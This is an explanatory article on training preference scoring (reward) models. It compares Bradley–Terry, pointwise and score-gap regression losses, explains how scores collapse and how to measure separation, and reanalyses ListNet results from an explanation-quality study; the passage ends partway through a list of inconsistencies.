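# Combining contrastive and regression losses in preference scoring models

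## Preference scores and how they collapse

A preference scoring model, or scorer, is a neural network that takes an item in a context and returns one number estimating how much people will like the item. The item may be an answer to a question, an image made from a caption or a recording of a synthetic voice. Engineers usually build a scorer by taking an existing language model and adding a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into the score, as Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When developers use the score to train another model, they call the scorer a reward model.

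The two main ways to train a preference scorer are regression, which fits its scores to people's ratings, and contrastive training, which compares items in pairs and pushes the better one's score above the worse one's. Either method can lead to score collapse, where the scores are too close together, or take too few distinct values, to separate good items from bad. Many systems combine the two methods, partly to try to prevent collapse.

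### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a preference score is ranking. Listening tests for synthetic speech are slow and expensive, so *UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict the mean opinion score, the average rating listeners give a recording on a five-point scale. Researchers can then compare speech systems without a new panel of listeners.

A second use is picking the best of several answers, known as best-of-N sampling. In the experiments of *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a scorer rated them, and only the highest-scoring one was kept. Scorers that do well on benchmarks tend to pick better answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between scorers' average results on its benchmark and the quality of the answers they picked.

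Reinforcement learning needs more from the numbers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out the standard procedure in two steps. Developers first train a reward model or choose a public one. Then they let a language model, which the literature calls the policy, write answers to a set of prompts, score those answers, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity they maximise is

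$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

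The policy learns from differences between rewards. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, there is no basis for making one more probable than another. Razin and colleagues measured these differences with reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. They proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Dividing every gap by 20 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 400 and raises this lower bound about sevenfold. They also proved, in a simplified setting where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, that a reward model with perfect ordering can make the policy improve arbitrarily slowly, and more slowly than a far less accurate model with wider gaps would. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because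 it only needs the best answer to score highest.

*Think Before You Score* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring single scores to direct comparisons between answers in reinforcement learning. First, a model that judges pairs may change its preference when the two answers swap places, which would send the policy contradictory signals. Second, comparing every pair requires many more judgments, since 16 answers need only 16 scores but form 120 pairs. Comparing only some of the pairs makes each answer's reward depend on which other answers it happened to be compared with.

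### Ratings, choices and strengths of preference

Preference scoring models learn from three kinds of label: ratings of single items, choices between two items, and graded strengths of preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected all three for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

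The stated preferences mostly agreed with the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale loses distinctions that people can make when they see two answers side by side. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people also often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

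Recording only which of two items is preferred also loses how strong the preference is. *TryOnReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scores images of a person dressed in a chosen garment, gives the example of two pairs of images, one rated 5 and 4, the other 5 and 1. The two pairs are identical if only the choices are recorded. Graded strengths keep the distinction and set a stricter target, because the difference between two scores must then have the correct magnitude as well as the correct sign (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences*).

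### Three losses

A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. The model predicts a score $s_i$ for item $i$, which has rating $y_i$. For items $i$ and $j$, the predicted gap is $s_i - s_j$ and the rated gap is $y_i - y_j$.

The Bradley–Terry loss comes from a statistical model of 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

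$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The loss on a pair with preferred item $w$ and rejected item $l$ is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The contrastive loss falls as the preferred item's score rises further above the other item's. The formula doesn't use ratings, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero point of a scorer trained this way is arbitrary.

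Pointwise regression treats each item alone:

$$L_{\mathrm{point}} = (s_i - y_i)^2$$

It is lowest when every score equals that item's own rating.

Score-gap regression applies the same squared error to differences:

$$L_{\mathrm{gap}} = \big((s_i - s_j) - (y_i - y_j)\big)^2$$

The loss on rating differences is lowest when the predicted gap between two responses equals the rated gap, regardless of where the pair falls on the scale. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this loss, which it calls value difference regression, with regression on individual ratings, which it calls value regression.

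The three losses can differ sharply on the same prediction. If a scorer gives 9 and 6 to two items rated 5 and 2, the score-gap loss is zero and the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.05, but the pointwise loss is 16 for each item. If the scorer instead gives them 3.6 and 3.4, the pointwise loss drops to about 2 for each item, even though the scorer barely separates the two. The score-gap loss rises to 7.84 and the Bradley–Terry loss to 0.60.

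Other hybrids handle graded preferences. For its language model Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the predicted gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefit shrank at larger scale. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick such margins by hand, without modeling how people assign the grades. Their method instead learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

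The word "contrastive" causes some confusion here, because it has two uses. Lambert applies it to the Bradley–Terry loss, which concerns order. Saeki and colleagues apply it to a loss on gaps:

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \max\big(0,\; |(s_i - s_j) - (y_i - y_j)| - \alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a tolerance below which errors cost nothing. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) keeps the name and adds this loss to ordinary squared error. By its formula it is a relative of score-gap regression, and the difference from Bradley–Terry matters in practice. Under a loss on order, a preferred item can never be too far ahead. Under a loss on gaps it can. In what follows, "contrastive term" on its own means a loss on order.

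### Three ways to collapse

Suppose people have rated five answers to one question, A to E, at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

One scorer gives them 3.10, 3.05, 3.00, 2.95 and 2.90, which compresses the scores but keeps their order. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, call scores squeezed into a narrow range "score compression" and consider it a main reason why reinforcement learning fails with some reward models. The harm depends on how the scores are used. Sorting the answers or picking the best one works as well as before. In reinforcement learning, dividing every reward gap by 20 has the same effect on the objective above as multiplying $\lambda$ by 20, so the policy hardly moves from its starting point.

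This kind of collapse is also the easiest to repair. Multiplying each score's distance from 3 by 20 restores the original ratings. Razin and colleagues note that practitioners commonly normalise rewards to a standard scale for this sort of reason. However, a scorer may give widely spread scores overall but similar scores to the answers that one policy tends to write, and a single rescaling for the whole dataset leaves those scores relatively close together.

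A different scorer gives A to E the scores 2.95, 3.05, 3.10, 2.90 and 3.00. These are the same five numbers as before, but attached to the wrong answers, so the scores are both compressed and in the wrong order. Stretching the scale would only make the mistakes larger.

The last scorer shows clustering. Its scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 cover most of the scale but take only two values, so they do not separate A from B or C. Clustering is common when a language model scores responses by writing a digit. *Poolwise* (2026) tested three such judges on a five-point scale and found that the top rating was the most probable digit for 55% to 77% of responses, depending on the judge. Averaging the digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives finer scores, but these still cluster near the top of the scale, with a median between 4.6 and 4.9. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) likewise found that language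 models frequently gave identical scores to different responses, and that they did considerably better when they only had to select the best one.

### Measuring how well scores separate items

Researchers mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the scorer puts the preferred item higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the sign of the gap between the two scores matters, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 3. The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark's answers may mislead when the policy writes very different ones. Ties also need a scoring rule, and *Long-form RewardBench* counts them as errors.

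Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's version is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it carries the same information as pairwise accuracy on those items. Neither version changes when the gaps between scores shrink if the order stays the same. Both treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, so they are poorly suited to best-of-N sampling.

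The separation ratio does register size. Bailleux and colleagues define it as

$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of predicted scores}}{\text{standard deviation of rated scores}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the scores are compressed, and a ratio near 1 means that they spread as widely as the ratings. The ratio does not measure order, so a scorer that reversed every rating would still get exactly 1. It also depends on units, and Bradley–Terry training does not tie scores to the rating scale, so a ratio of 0.5 or 4 from such a scorer is hard to interpret by itself. If researchers pool many questions before computing the ratio, large differences between questions can hide nearly equal scores among answers to the same question.

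Full-order accuracy is the strictest of the four. It is the share of groups of $K$ items that the scorer puts in exactly the right order, and Li and colleagues call it strict K-way accuracy. Five items have 120 possible orders, so guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the scorer swaps two neighbours in a group of five, the whole group fails even though the other nine pairs are right. *Thinking in Structures* (2026) calls exact matching overly harsh on nearly correct orderings and also reports pairwise accuracy. When items have equal ratings, there is no single correct order, so *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) accepts items of equal true quality in either order.

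For the five answers above, with ties counted as errors, the measures come out as follows.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation | Separation ratio | Full order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, order intact | 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Compressed, order lost | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| Clustered | 60% | 0.87 | 1.04 | No |

The two compressed scorers have the same separation ratio, although one ranks the answers perfectly and the other does no better than chance. The clustered scorer has a nearly ideal ratio and a high rank correlation, yet anyone using it to pick the best answer would have to choose at random among three.

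## What each loss does to one pair of scores

Suppose people rated two answers to the same prompt 4 and 2, and a collapsed scorer gives both 3. The rated gap is 2 and the predicted gap is 0. Training moves the scores down the slope of the loss, so the steeper the slope at this point, the faster the two scores separate.

The predicted gap, $d$, is the first score minus the second. A loss's pull on the gap is the rate at which the loss falls as $d$ grows. A positive pull increases $d$, and a negative pull decreases it.

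The first score is 1 too low and the second 1 too high, so the pointwise regression loss is $1 + 1 = 2$. Its slope is $2(3-4) = -2$ in the first score and $2(3-2) = 2$ in the second, so training raises the first and lowers the second. The score-gap loss is $(0-2)^2 = 4$, and its slope in the gap is $2(0-2) = -4$. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or 0.693, and its slope in the gap is $\sigma(0) - 1 = -0.5$. The table gives each loss and its pull at three predicted gaps, with the midpoint of the two scores held at 3.

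| Loss | Scores 3 and 3 (gap 0) | Scores 4 and 2 (gap 2) | Scores 5 and 1 (gap 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, summed | 2, pull 2 | 0, pull 0 | 2, pull −2 |
| Score-gap | 4, pull 4 | 0, pull 0 | 4, pull −4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.693, pull 0.5 | 0.127, pull 0.119 | 0.018, pull 0.018 |

If the two scores could move freely, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would change them from 3 and 3 to 3.2 and 2.8 under pointwise regression, 3.4 and 2.6 under score-gap regression, and 3.05 and 2.95 under the Bradley–Terry loss.

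The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $d$ has magnitude $1 - \sigma(d)$, the probability the model gives to the choice people did not make. This magnitude never reaches zero, so the loss keeps widening a gap that is already correct. It never exceeds 1, however badly the model has misordered the pair. The gradients of the squared losses are proportional to the error and reverse direction once the predicted gap passes the rated one.

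For a collapsed pair whose ratings differ by $g$, pointwise regression exerts a pull of $g$, score-gap regression $2g$ and the Bradley–Terry loss 0.5. With ratings of 4 and 3.8, the pulls are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore the strongest of the three when the ratings differ by less than 0.25, and the weakest when they differ by more than 0.5.

A simulation by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, fits this pattern. They trained two identical networks on the same matched pairs, one with cross-entropy on each item's yes-or-no label separately and the other with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry network ordered pairs much more accurately when the true difference was close to zero. The result supports the argument only by analogy, because the first network was trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error.

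### Squared error already contains the gap

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two errors, each a prediction minus its rating. Expanding the squares gives

$$(e_1+e_2)^2 + (e_1-e_2)^2 = 2e_1^2 + 2e_2^2,$$

because the cross terms cancel. Dividing by 2,

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2 + \tfrac12(e_1-e_2)^2.$$

The difference $e_1 - e_2$ equals $(s_1 - s_2) - (y_1 - y_2)$, which is the error in the predicted gap. The sum $e_1 + e_2$ is twice the error in the midpoint of the two scores. Pointwise squared error is therefore half the score-gap loss plus a penalty on the midpoint.

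The collapsed pair has errors of −1 and 1. Its midpoint is right, so the whole loss of 2 comes from the gap. A model that scores the same answers 5 and 3 has errors of 1 and 1. Its loss is also 2, but all of it comes from the midpoint because the gap is right. Pointwise regression therefore assigns the same loss to a scorer that cannot separate the answers and to one that separates them by the right amount but scores both a point too high.

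Adding a score-gap term with weight $\lambda$ changes the balance:

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \lambda(e_1-e_2)^2 = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2 + \left(\tfrac12+\lambda\right)(e_1-e_2)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on gap errors triples. The collapsed scorer's loss rises from 2 to 6, while the shifted scorer's stays at 2. The extra term adds no information about the answers. If the model can match both ratings exactly, the best scores are 4 and 2 with or without the term. If the model cannot match every rating, the term determines which errors remain. It also makes the gap grow faster during training.

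Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024), in *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses*, prove this for any number of items. Mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean, and the variance equals half the squared gap error averaged over all pairs. A program can therefore compute the gap term in one pass, without forming the pairs. When the pairs all come from one prompt, the gap term cancels anything that shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt equally.

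The same split explains how two scorers with equal squared error can differ widely in ranking accuracy. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) constructs pairs of forecasts in which each forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with its own target and an expected squared error of 1.40. Changing only how each forecast relates to the other forecast's target moves the expected correlation across the pair from 0.371 to 0.032. With two items, that correlation can only be 1 or −1, so these values correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 69% and 52%.

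A small enough squared error guarantees the right order. If the scorer ties or misorders a pair with rated gap $g$, its gap error is at least $g$, so by the identity its summed squared error is at least $g^2/2$. For ratings of 4 and 2, this threshold is 2, which is the loss of the collapsed pair. For ratings of 4 and 3.8, it is only 0.02, so a scorer can get many near-ties wrong and still have a very low regression loss.

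*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out that the contrastive Bradley–Terry loss never changes by more than the gap between the two scores does, so accurate individual scores keep the loss close to its value at the true scores. This guarantee is loose for near-ties, where the loss is almost the same whether the scores put the pair narrowly in the right order or narrowly in the wrong one.

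### What comparisons leave open

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and that it can differ from one prompt to the next. This is harmless when a single scorer ranks answers to one prompt. But they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero point.

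Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards 0. Pointwise regression already includes a similar penalty, the $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2$ term in the identity, which pulls the midpoint towards the average of the two ratings instead. They therefore needed no adjustment for reward models trained on ratings of single items. A score-gap term would not have helped because, like the contrastive loss, it does not depend on the midpoint.

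Comparisons can also fail to determine the scale of the scores. Suppose a scorer already orders every training pair correctly. Doubling all its scores always lowers the loss on every pair, because it doubles every gap. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores is best. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which one player beats another five times out of five. The best-fitting probability of a win is 1, which requires an infinite gap.

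In practice the gap grows slowly, because the pull shrinks as the gap widens. Once the gap is large, each further unit takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Training also tends to stop early. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that the most common practice is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. If a scorer is trained only on consistent comparisons, the final spread of its scores therefore depends largely on the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty on the weights.

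Disagreement between annotators fixes the scale of the scores. If nine out of ten people prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, which gives a gap of $\log 9$, or 2.20. More generally, *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best gap is the log-odds of the preference and the best scorer is the true reward function. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimates converge to the true rewards, up to an additive constant, and recommends comparing items of fairly similar quality. Pairs with near-unanimous agreement are poor evidence about scale, because the difference between 99% and 99.9% agreement is hard to measure but adds 2.3 to the gap.

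For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the predicted gap, but the resulting loss still has no finite target. With a margin of 2, the loss for a pair with equal scores rises from 0.693 to 2.127. When the predicted gap reaches 2, the loss is 0.693 and its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.5, so training continues to widen a gap that already matches the ratings. With a predicted gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the loss is 2.127 even though the order is correct. Wang and colleagues warn that such a high loss may push the model away from correct predictions.

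### Adding a squared gap term

A squared loss on the gap is lowest at a finite gap. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses such a loss to train a language model directly on preferences, because the same answer in each of its pairs always wins. That loss sets the same target gap for every pair, whereas ratings can give each pair its own target.

For the worked pair, the sum of the two terms with equal weights is

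$$L(d) = -\log\sigma(d) + (d-2)^2.$$

Both terms are convex, so there is one minimum, where the slope is zero:

$$2(d-2) = 1-\sigma(d).$$

At $d = 2$ the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.119, so the Bradley–Terry term still widens the gap. The gap stops growing at $d = 2.057$, within 3% of the rated gap, where both sides are about 0.113. The combined loss does not constrain the midpoint of the two scores.

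If pointwise regression replaces the gap term, the condition becomes $d - 2 = 1 - \sigma(d)$, because the pointwise squared error contains only half the gap loss. The gap settles at 2.11 and the midpoint is fixed at 3, so the scores are 4.05 and 1.95.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the gap settles.

| Bradley–Terry weight ÷ gap weight | Predicted gap at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.006 |
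| 1 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.08 |

The gap grows slowly because the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss shrinks as the gap widens. For a clearly separated pair, the regression term therefore determines the size of the gap across a wide range of weights. Minimizing either term gives the same order in this example, but the orders can differ when a ranking loss compares whole lists.

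When two responses have equal ratings, the contrastive term determines which one scores higher. With equal weights on the two losses, the predicted gap is 0.22 in favour of the response annotators prefer, whereas score-gap regression alone would give 0. If the preferred response is rated one point lower than the other, the predicted gap is −0.67, so the scorer still follows the ratings, but the gap is smaller than the rated gap.

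Glickman's remedy for infinite gaps is similar. He compares several penalties, including a squared penalty on each player's strength. That penalty also makes the gap finite, but it pulls all strengths towards a common value, whereas the score-gap term pulls each gap towards its rated size. A scorer that relies on the squared penalty is therefore more stable, but its scores are somewhat compressed.

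The rating scale matters as much as the weights, so a weight that works on one scale can't be reused on another without adjustment. If developers convert the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of 4 and 2 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the rated gap shrinks to 0.5. Equal weights now give a predicted gap of 0.67, which is a third too wide, because the squared term has become weaker while the Bradley–Terry term has stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rated gap is 50, and the Bradley–Terry term has practically no effect on the minimum.

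### Why least squares shrinks scores

The analysis so far assumes that the model can give each answer any score. Real scorers work from features that predict ratings imperfectly, so even ideal regression compresses the scores.

Suppose a scorer can tell only which of two equally common kinds an answer belongs to. Answers of the better kind are rated 4 three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise, and the proportions are reversed for the worse kind. If the scorer gives the better kind 4 and the worse kind 2, its scores match the spread of the ratings, but a quarter of them are off by 2 points, for a mean squared error of 1. Giving every answer 3 also has an error of 1. The error is lowest, at 0.75, when the scorer gives each kind its average rating, 3.5 or 2.5. The predicted gap between the kinds is then 1 point, although every rating is either 2 or 4.

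In general, the score that minimises expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average rating of all answers with the same features. Call it $f$, and write each rating as $y = f + \varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are, so it is uncorrelated with $f$, and the covariance of $f$ with $y$ is just the variance of $f$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{corr}(f,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(f)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}.$$

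The right-hand side is the separation ratio. If an ideal least-squares scorer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, the scores are spread half as widely as the ratings. In the example, both numbers are exactly 0.5.

The scorer need not be ideal for this to hold. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) splits mean squared error into three parts:

$$(\mu_s-\mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_s\sigma_y(1-\rho),$$

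where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the scores and ratings, and $\rho$ is their correlation. With $\rho$ fixed and positive, the sum is lowest at $\sigma_s = \rho\sigma_y$. Matching the spread of the ratings would remove the middle part but raise the last one by more. Any scorer that can stretch or shrink its own output will therefore end up with a separation ratio equal to its correlation on the training data, if training reaches the minimum.

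Wan and colleagues saw this effect when their forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks came out almost flat. The flatness largely disappeared when the same models forecast trading volume, which is much more predictable. Training on correlation alone improved the ranking but made the forecasts over 20 times as widely spread as the returns. Training on the sum of squared error and a correlation term nearly tripled the correlation while keeping the spread close to that of the target. The correlation term plays a role similar to that of a Bradley–Terry loss, improving the order while squared error holds the scale.

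Comparing the separation ratio with the correlation helps to diagnose a collapsed scorer. The order-preserving scorer in the earlier five-answer example has a separation ratio of 0.05 and a correlation of 1 with the ratings. Stopping training too soon or penalizing the weights heavily could explain the low ratio, but noisy ratings could not, since ideal regression would have given a ratio of 1. If a scorer has a ratio of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, spreading its scores further would increase squared error, so it needs better features or less noisy ratings.

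Ideal shrinkage does not harm the ranking. *REAL* (2026) proves that the conditional mean also achieves the highest possible correlation with the ratings, as does any shifted or positively scaled version of it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) adds that squared error recovers the true order even when individual ratings often violate it, unless the noise is so biased that worse items get higher ratings on average.

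Rescaling can turn the scores of 3.5 and 2.5 back into 4 and 2, which raises the squared error from 0.75 to 1. If the two scores have lost their correct order, though, rescaling cannot restore it.

In this example, adding a Bradley–Terry term to score-gap regression widens the gap between the two scores, but only slightly at equal weights. If we compare one answer of each kind and discard ties, the better kind wins nine times out of ten. The Bradley–Terry loss alone would therefore give a gap of 2.20, while score-gap regression alone would give 1. Adding the two losses with equal weights, and applying the Bradley–Terry term only to untied pairs, gives a gap of about 1.05.

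### When the features are the same

A neural network cannot adjust two scores independently, because the same weights produce both. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{BT}} = \big(\sigma(d)-1\big)\,\nabla_\theta(s_w-s_l),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first factor is the pull from the table, with its sign reversed. The second is the effect of changing the weights on the gap. The score-gap loss has the same second factor, with $2(d-2)$ in front for the worked pair.

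If the features of the two answers are identical, the model gives both the same score whatever its weights, and the second factor is zero. This could happen if a scorer reads only the first part of each answer and the two differ only near the end. The Bradley–Terry loss stays at 0.693 and the score-gap loss at 4. Pointwise regression can still move the shared score $s$, but its loss is

$$(s-4)^2+(s-2)^2 = 2(s-3)^2+2,$$

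which is lowest at $s = 3$. Every weighted sum of the three terms leaves the answers tied, and any sum that includes pointwise regression gives both a 3. Lee and colleagues note the same limit for linear scorers. If the features do not vary between answers to a prompt, every gap the model can express is zero.

When two answers have only slightly different features, the model can still score them differently, but a large gap is hard to learn. A linear scoring layer computes the gap by multiplying its weights by the difference between the answers' features. If that difference has length 0.01, the weights need a length of at least 200 to produce a gap of 2, and any penalty on large weights makes this harder. Fine-tuning the whole network can move the features apart, but the Bradley–Terry updates are weak while the features are close.

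## An explanation scorer whose regression scores collapsed

Bailleux and colleagues saw a regression scorer's scores collapse on a task that should have been easy. Their items come from e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explain why one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. One pair is "A man is playing guitar on stage" and "A musician is performing". The scorer sees five explanations for each pair, in tiers called gold, good, fair, poor and nonsense. People wrote the gold explanations, and the rest come from templates. The fair one only asserts that the first sentence supports the second, the poor one argues for the wrong label, and the nonsense one is about penguin migration.

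The ratings are synthetic too. A program draws each rating at random from its tier's range, such as 0.70 to 1.00 for gold and 0.50 to 0.85 for good, then adjusts it slightly for features such as length or the word "because". The ranges overlap, so a fair explanation sometimes gets a higher rating than a good one.

The paper compares five losses. RankNet sums the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs in a set, although the paper also lists a separate Bradley–Terry scorer trained on binary preferences. ApproxNDCG is a smooth version of NDCG, a measure from search research that gives most weight to the top of a list. ListNet compares whole lists of scores with whole lists of ratings.

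| Loss | Separation ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.089 | 0.512 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.124 | 0.547 |
| RankNet | 0.341 | 0.682 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.523 | 0.721 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.920 |

On the guitar example, the regression scorer gave the five explanations 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, from gold to nonsense. The ListNet scorer gave them 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13. The regression scores are in the right order apart from a tie at the top, so stretching them would fix most of the problem here. But the regression scorer did worse on average than in this example. Over 200 held-out questions, it ordered 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for RankNet and 87% for ListNet.

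ListNet's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. The paper attributes all five rows to RoBERTa-base, but its appendix gives identical figures for squared error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG under DeBERTa-v3. With DeBERTa-v3, ListNet has a separation ratio of 0.847 and a rank correlation of 0.798. Another table gives 0.765 for RoBERTa with ListNet. ListNet is well ahead on any of these numbers, but 0.847 looks like the fair figure to compare with the other losses.

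### How ListNet works

ListNet first turns the ratings of the $n$ items in a set into probabilities, using the softmax function, and then does the same with the predicted scores:

$$P_y(i) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad P_s(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

*An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) describes these as each item's chance of coming top of the list, according to the ratings and the scores respectively. The loss is the cross entropy between the two:

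$$L_{\mathrm{ListNet}} = -\sum_i P_y(i)\,\log P_s(i)$$

One could instead compare the probabilities of complete orderings, but the number of orderings grows factorially with the length of the list. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) notes that ListNet users therefore usually compare only each item's probability of ranking first.

In the guitar example, the ratings are 0.92, 0.71, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.14, which become probabilities of 28%, 23%, 20%, 16% and 13%. The collapsed regression scores would give every explanation close to 20%. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, as *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) sets out. The slope would therefore be -0.081 for the gold score, which training would raise, and 0.067 for the nonsense score, which training would lower. The slopes are all zero only when each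 score equals its rating plus a constant shared by the whole set.

So ListNet is a loss on gaps, although researchers classify it as a ranking loss. With two items, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the predicted gap, and ListNet becomes a Bradley–Terry loss in which a share $\sigma(y_1-y_2)$ of the judges prefer the first item. Because the judges disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, $y_1-y_2$. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) treats this finite target as a defect. If two items are rated 2 and 1, correctly ordered scores of 20 and 1 give a loss of 5.11, far more than the 1.04 for reversed scores of 1 and 2.

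When ratings and scores all lie within a range of about 1, as they do here, the resemblance to score-gap regression is very close. The amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i<j}\big((s_i-s_j)-(y_i-y_j)\big)^2.$$

For the collapsed guitar scores, this gives 0.035, close to the exact value of 0.034. The loss that kept the scores apart was therefore approximately score-gap regression over all ten pairs.

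### Why the regression scores were so narrow

Bailleux and colleagues argue that squared error produces conservative estimates and that ListNet gives stronger gradients, but neither point explains a tenfold difference in spread.

Ideal least squares also shrinks scores, but only until the separation ratio equals the correlation with the ratings. Here the ratio is 0.089 and the correlation is roughly 0.5, though the comparison is approximate because the paper reports rank correlation. Stretching the scores almost sixfold around their mean would have cut the squared error from about 92% of the ratings' variance to 74%. The network's last layer can do that just by enlarging its weights.

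Random ratings don't explain the collapse either. Based on the printed ranges, a scorer that recognised each explanation's tier and predicted that tier's average rating would reach a ratio and a correlation of about 0.93. The tiers should be easy to recognise, since four of them come from a handful of stock sentences.

The squared-error slope for the gold explanation in the guitar example is $2(0.51-0.92) = -0.82$, ten times as steep as ListNet's, but the AdamW optimiser largely cancels constant factors like this. Pointwise squared error also contains half the score-gap loss, so both losses have the same target gaps.

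The remaining explanation is that the regression scorer failed to fit the data. Its ratio rose slowly from 0.045 after the first training pass to 0.088 after the forty-fifth, and then stopped rising. Bailleux and colleagues used the same training settings for every loss, so the settings may have suited ListNet but not regression. A search over learning rates for the regression scorer would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

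Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile with each other:

- The regression scorer finished with a training loss of 0.034, but scores as narrow as those in the validation data should leave an error of at least 0.06. It may have fitted the training set and failed to generalise, which would be odd with so many stock sentences.
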